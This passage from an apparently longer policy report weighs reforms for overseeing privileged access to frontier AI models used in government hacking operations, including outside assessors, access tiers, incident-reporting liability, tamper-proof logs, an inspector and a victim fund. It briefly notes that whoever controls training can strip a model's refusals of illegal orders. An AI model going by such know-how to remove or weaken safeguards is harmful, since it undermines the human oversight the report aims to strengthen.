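Current models are nowhere near replacing an army, and leads have lasted only months. This is reassuring about 2026, but the report is mainly about later systems. If those were much stronger, a lead of a few months could be dangerous.

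Sharing access also creates more opportunities for theft and misuse, as the analyst's case shows. Limiting access to a few institutions, such as a legislature's technical staff and an independent testing body, weakens this objection.

Even if models are trained to refuse illegal orders, whoever controls the training can remove the refusals, and a model might mistake a lawful emergency order for an illegal one. Records and access held by a rival institution seem a better safeguard, because they don't depend on the model's judgement in a crisis.

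### Reforms and the gaps they would close

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on admission to controlled access. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. It also wants NIST, the federal standards institute, to publish criteria for trusted partners.

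Published criteria would show a rejected company what it lacked and let Congress ask why a particular firm had qualified. The assessors would be independent of AI developers, who give them no money. But the centres named for this role work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose decisions they were checking.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that an independent body sort AI systems into three tiers based on their abilities, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. Each system would go into the strictest tier that any one of these factors indicates. An agent that can act for long periods without supervision could therefore be placed in the strictest tier even if its other abilities were moderate. In the analyst's case, the logs required in that tier would lead investigators to the firm and perhaps to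 him, but only if the model was hosted and somebody already suspected an attack.

The Super Intelligence Force has reportedly urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. The only available account is *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the news page of Emergent, a software vendor. Such a rule would make honest reporting less risky for companies, but it would need an exception for those that had ignored earlier warnings.

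| Proposal | Gap it would narrow in the case | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors and published partner criteria (Federation of American Scientists) | Nobody can check why the firm received early access | What its staff do afterwards |
| Access tiers set by an independent body (*MAIAM*) | Investigators may be unable to trace a request to a person | Models on government servers; whether a target was approved |
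| More demanding audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Outsiders can't tell whether the provider missed a warning | The firm's and the government's records |
| Limited liability for those who report (Emergent) | The provider may keep quiet to avoid penalties | Attacks the provider never notices |
| Access shared among independent institutions (*AI-Enabled Coups*) | Leaders may control both the model and its logs | An ordinary employee's misuse |

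None of these proposals would bring together the requests and the approved targets, or pay the hosting company. The eight safeguards proposed for AI operations in the hacking programme include logs that nobody can alter. These would preserve the evidence, but someone would still have to decide who may read it.

Congress could give one inspector the right to see the provider's logs, the firm's traffic and the list of approved targets. The inspector could then look for attacks on unapproved systems without waiting for a complaint. Providers would have to keep records for longer than 30 days, agencies would have to trust an outsider with details of live operations, and the combined records would be a target for spies. Having the inspector read the records in a secure government facility would reduce the risk of spying.

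Compensation needs a separate, simpler fix. Congress could make the bond compulsory, pay forfeited money to victims, and let them apply to a government fund without naming their attacker. The fund could then pay the hosting company while the operation stayed secret.
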